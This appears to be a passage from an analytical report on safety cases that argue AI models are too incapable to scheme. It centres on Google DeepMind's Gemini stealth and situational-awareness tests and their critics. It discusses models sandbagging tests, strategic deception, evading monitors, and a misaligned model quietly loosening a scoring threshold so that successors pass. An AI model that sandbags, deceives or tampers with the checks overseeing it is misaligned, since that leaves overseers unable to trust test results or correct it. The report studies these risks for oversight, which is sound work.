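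The reviewers praised the safety case's clear structure, its thoughtful tests and the decision to publish them. They also thought it stated its weak points more openly than most public justifications for releasing a model. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on the two most informative stealth tests, which involve covering its tracks and evading a monitor. The reviewers thought this was moderate evidence that the model lacked top human-level stealth on tasks like these, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use.

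The reviewers' other findings on the tests were less favourable. Nine of the eleven situational-awareness tests require the same insight, that the model must edit a configuration file to finish its task, so they counted about three distinct tests instead of eleven. A model could also fail these tests because it is bad at using tools. In one stealth test, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection, which is weak evidence against the claim. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged that the models might be sandbagging but did not rule it out.

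Sandbagging also weakens a safety case that needs only one of two limitations to hold. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the model lacks stealth and 90% sure that it lacks situational awareness. If the two doubts are independent, the assessor can be 99% sure that the model lacks at least one. But a model that sandbags could fake both weaknesses at once, and the assessor's confidence might then be little more than 90%.

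The argument also fails if severe harm does not require both abilities. The reviewers pointed out that the software around a model can supply what the model lacks, for instance by putting details of the deployment into its prompt. They also gave two examples of serious damage done without stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after faulty code sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

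The Knight Capital loss and the CrowdStrike outage were both accidents, so they do not show that a saboteur would find such an opportunity. The Knight Capital loss also falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike outage exceeds it, and is good evidence that ordinary oversight can miss a single change with enormous consequences.

Phuong and colleagues did not specify whether the system was the model alone or the model with its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also never defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold. The reviewers could not establish whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release. If it was only a research exercise, these gaps matter less, but nobody should then cite it as a reason to release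 a model.

They recommend that developers state which decision a case supports, which version and setting it covers, how they chose the test thresholds, which parts are weakest, and what would overturn the conclusion. For each remaining defeater, a developer should estimate the risk and justify accepting it. Google DeepMind had listed many defeaters itself, such as an AI acting too fast for people to follow, but had not estimated the risk from any of them.

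### The safety engineers' objection

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) contend that safety cases like this one start in the wrong place, because AI researchers have borrowed the idea of a safety case without much of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they start the design, and keep it up to date until the system retires. AI developers tend to write theirs after training and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. The paper's view is that aircraft are safe to fly because of careful engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they don't crash in tests.

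If AI developers leave out these methods, the record of safety cases elsewhere no longer gives them a good reason to use safety cases for AI. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision someone has already made. Greenblatt, who wrote the essay on misaligned behaviour in current models, has a related worry and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risk throughout development.

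Alignment researchers would probably reply that nobody designs a model's abilities the way an engineer designs a wing, so the argument has to rely more on tests. They might add that Clymer and colleagues said their framework could also apply to decisions about training.

Tests are necessary, but evidence from development would make a claim about a model's limits much stronger. For example, a developer that has removed a dangerous subject from the training data has a reason to expect the model to lack that knowledge, and knows that adding the material back could end the limit. If test results are the only evidence for a limit, it may vanish in the next training run without anyone having decided to remove it.

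### Rewriting a weak claim

Suppose the company from the water-utility example writes in its safety case that "the model is unreliable at long tasks". This would still be true if the model broke into a utility on one attempt in three. A better claim would be (all the numbers here and in the table are invented):

> Version 3 of the model, used through the company's website by someone without professional hacking skills, succeeds in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts to take over a water utility's control systems. This claim expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if any attempt gets past stage 8 of the 12-stage practice attack.

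| What the company must state | The company's answer |
|---|---|
| Task | Take over the control systems, starting from a stolen employee password |
| Success rate that would matter | 1 in 10,000, because the company expects at most 100 attempts before the claim expires and accepts a 1% chance that any of them succeeds |
| Elicitation effort | Training on 500 worked examples, four scaffolds and ten times a customer's computing budget; progress levelled off at four times |
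| Result and margin | No success in 30,000 attempts on varied practice networks; the best attempt reached stage 5 |
| Link from test to harm | The practice networks run the same control software as real utilities but have no defenders, so they should be easier; two human specialists completed the attack |
| Defeaters | A customer might build a better scaffold, a skilled person might correct the model's mistakes, or the model might have held back |
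| What ends the claim | The expiry date, an attempt that gets past stage 8, or any change to the model, its tools or its scaffold |

The maximum acceptable success rate depends on how many attempts the company expects, not on a general sense of what counts as unreliable. If the company expected 10,000 attempts instead of 100, the rate would have to be below one in a million, and showing that would take about 3 million runs without a success. Limiting the number of attempts would probably be a better option.

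The stage a model reaches can give a warning that its success rate cannot, because the success rate may stay at zero while the model gets closer to finishing. In this example, a new scaffold once took the previous model two stages further. The same gain would take version 3 to stage 7, so an attempt that got past stage 8 would mean the company had underestimated the effect of better tools.

The company answers each defeater separately. The stage-8 alarm covers better scaffolds if the company also checks its customers' logs. The claim excludes skilled attackers, so the company needs another argument for them. The company also reports its checks for sandbagging and how much doubt remains about whether the model held back.

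A claim that a model lacks a capability needs a stated success rate, as Google's tests show. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google counted a hacking challenge as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 10 to 200 attempts. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card for the next version, Google DeepMind appears to apply a stricter standard to situational awareness. The model solved three challenges almost every time, but its performance on others was "inconsistent", so Google DeepMind concluded that it had not reached the alert threshold (the level at which it looks more closely at a risk).

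Consistency may be the right standard if scheming requires the model to succeed repeatedly, but one success may be enough if the model can save what it learns for later. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on the release, complains that Google gave no details. Without the success rates, outsiders cannot judge how close the model came to succeeding consistently.

A limit also depends on the setting. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues reused the Google DeepMind safety case for a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its software. They first kept the original's premise about human oversight, then withdrew it because a customer cannot assume that its staff watch an agent as closely as the developer's do.

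### A clumsy attacker and a careful grader

A safety case can contradict itself if the developer uses the same model in two roles. Suppose a developer argues that its model loses track of long jobs and therefore could not carry out complicated sabotage, but also relies on the model to read long transcripts of other agents' work and flag any sabotage. A model that loses track of long jobs may also lose track of long transcripts.

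A model can be unable to commit sabotage and still be reliable as a grader that checks for it, because recognising sabotage may be easier than committing it. To claim both in a safety case, the developer needs an upper limit on what the model can do at its best and a lower limit on its everyday performance as a grader. An average score on long tasks does not establish either limit.

The developer could test the grader separately by planting sabotage in 1,000 transcripts and counting how much the model catches. The transcripts should be as long and varied as the real ones, and some of the sabotage should be subtle. If the model catches only 60%, the developer has to include the missed 40% in its risk estimate. Like the claim about sabotage, that figure applies only to this version of the model.

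Google uses its models to write and maintain software, which may include the software that monitors and tests later models. The external reviewers describe how a misaligned model might slightly weaken a test, for example by loosening a scoring threshold, and a more capable successor might then pass it. They rated the plausibility of this scenario as low to moderate, but rising. A developer who uses a test as evidence that a model is incapable therefore also needs evidence that no model has tampered with the test.

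### Carrying a limit over to the next model

Phuong and colleagues expected their safety case to hold for immediate successors within four months. In the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, Google DeepMind similarly assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, no model the company develops before the next regular test will reach the critical level above that threshold.

The assumption is reasonable only if the gap between the two levels is larger than the progress a developer could make between tests. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved three of the eleven situational-awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro had mastered three awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, though its stealth was about the same. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of 12 hard hacking challenges, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 11.

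The reviewers point out that developers pursue this kind of progress deliberately, because situational awareness makes an agent more useful, as do the planning and creativity that stealth requires. Developers are therefore trying to improve some of the same abilities whose absence supports the safety case.

Google DeepMind ran a full evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro instead of relying on its assumption alone. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, requires another full assessment of a new version only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if Google believes that the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This is better than a fixed period of validity, but it leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

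The framework also allows Google to update an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the model is still far from the critical level. This can be sensible, since a test may prove too easy. When Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold for hacking, Google gave it 13 harder, more realistic challenges, and it completed none of them. But a company that can always write a harder test can keep claiming indefinitely that its models are far from the critical level. To prevent this, it should choose the new threshold before testing the next model and explain what was wrong with the old one.

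A developer can claim that a successor model has the same limitation as the previous one if it has evidence that the limitation still holds. It could run the successor on the tests where the previous model came closest to success, using the best scaffolds now available. If the results have barely changed, the old argument may still hold, but if they have improved a lot, the developer has to repeat the full set of tests before making the claim again.

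### What replaces the claim when it expires

How serious a finding is can depend on a model's capability limits. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google judged this very unlikely to cause severe harm because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. If a later model has the same propensity without those limits, that reason for accepting it no longer applies.

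Since April, Google's framework has included a capability level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches it, Google will periodically assess the remaining risk, and may take into account the model's propensities, its capabilities and the company's defences. If the risk from internal use is too high, Google will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning. However, the framework requires a safety case only at its higher, "critical" levels, which don't include this one. The argument that a model is incapable of scheming could therefore stop holding without Google having to write a new safety case to replace it.

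Evidence about propensity is unlikely to be enough to replace the inability claim. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when an AI auditor tried to provoke misbehaviour. Models that recognised a scenario as a test usually behaved better, so the true rate in similar situations might be higher, but everyday work may contain far fewer opportunities to misbehave than these scenarios do. A model that misbehaved in 2% of 1,000 such situations would cause 20 incidents, and defences that caught 90% would miss two. Google would therefore also need to show how many incidents its defences catch and how much harm the rest could do.

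A developer can also narrow its claim, as Anthropic has done, but it must then name the safeguard that covers what the narrower claim leaves out. If the invented company's model gets past stage 8, the company could check customers' identities, block requests that look like attacks and monitor accounts for repeated attempts. It would need to test each safeguard against people trying to get round it, including people using several accounts at once.

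This work takes time, so the company should start it while its model is still stuck at stage 5. If the claim expires before the replacement is ready, the company has no safety case for this use of the model and should restrict access until it has one.
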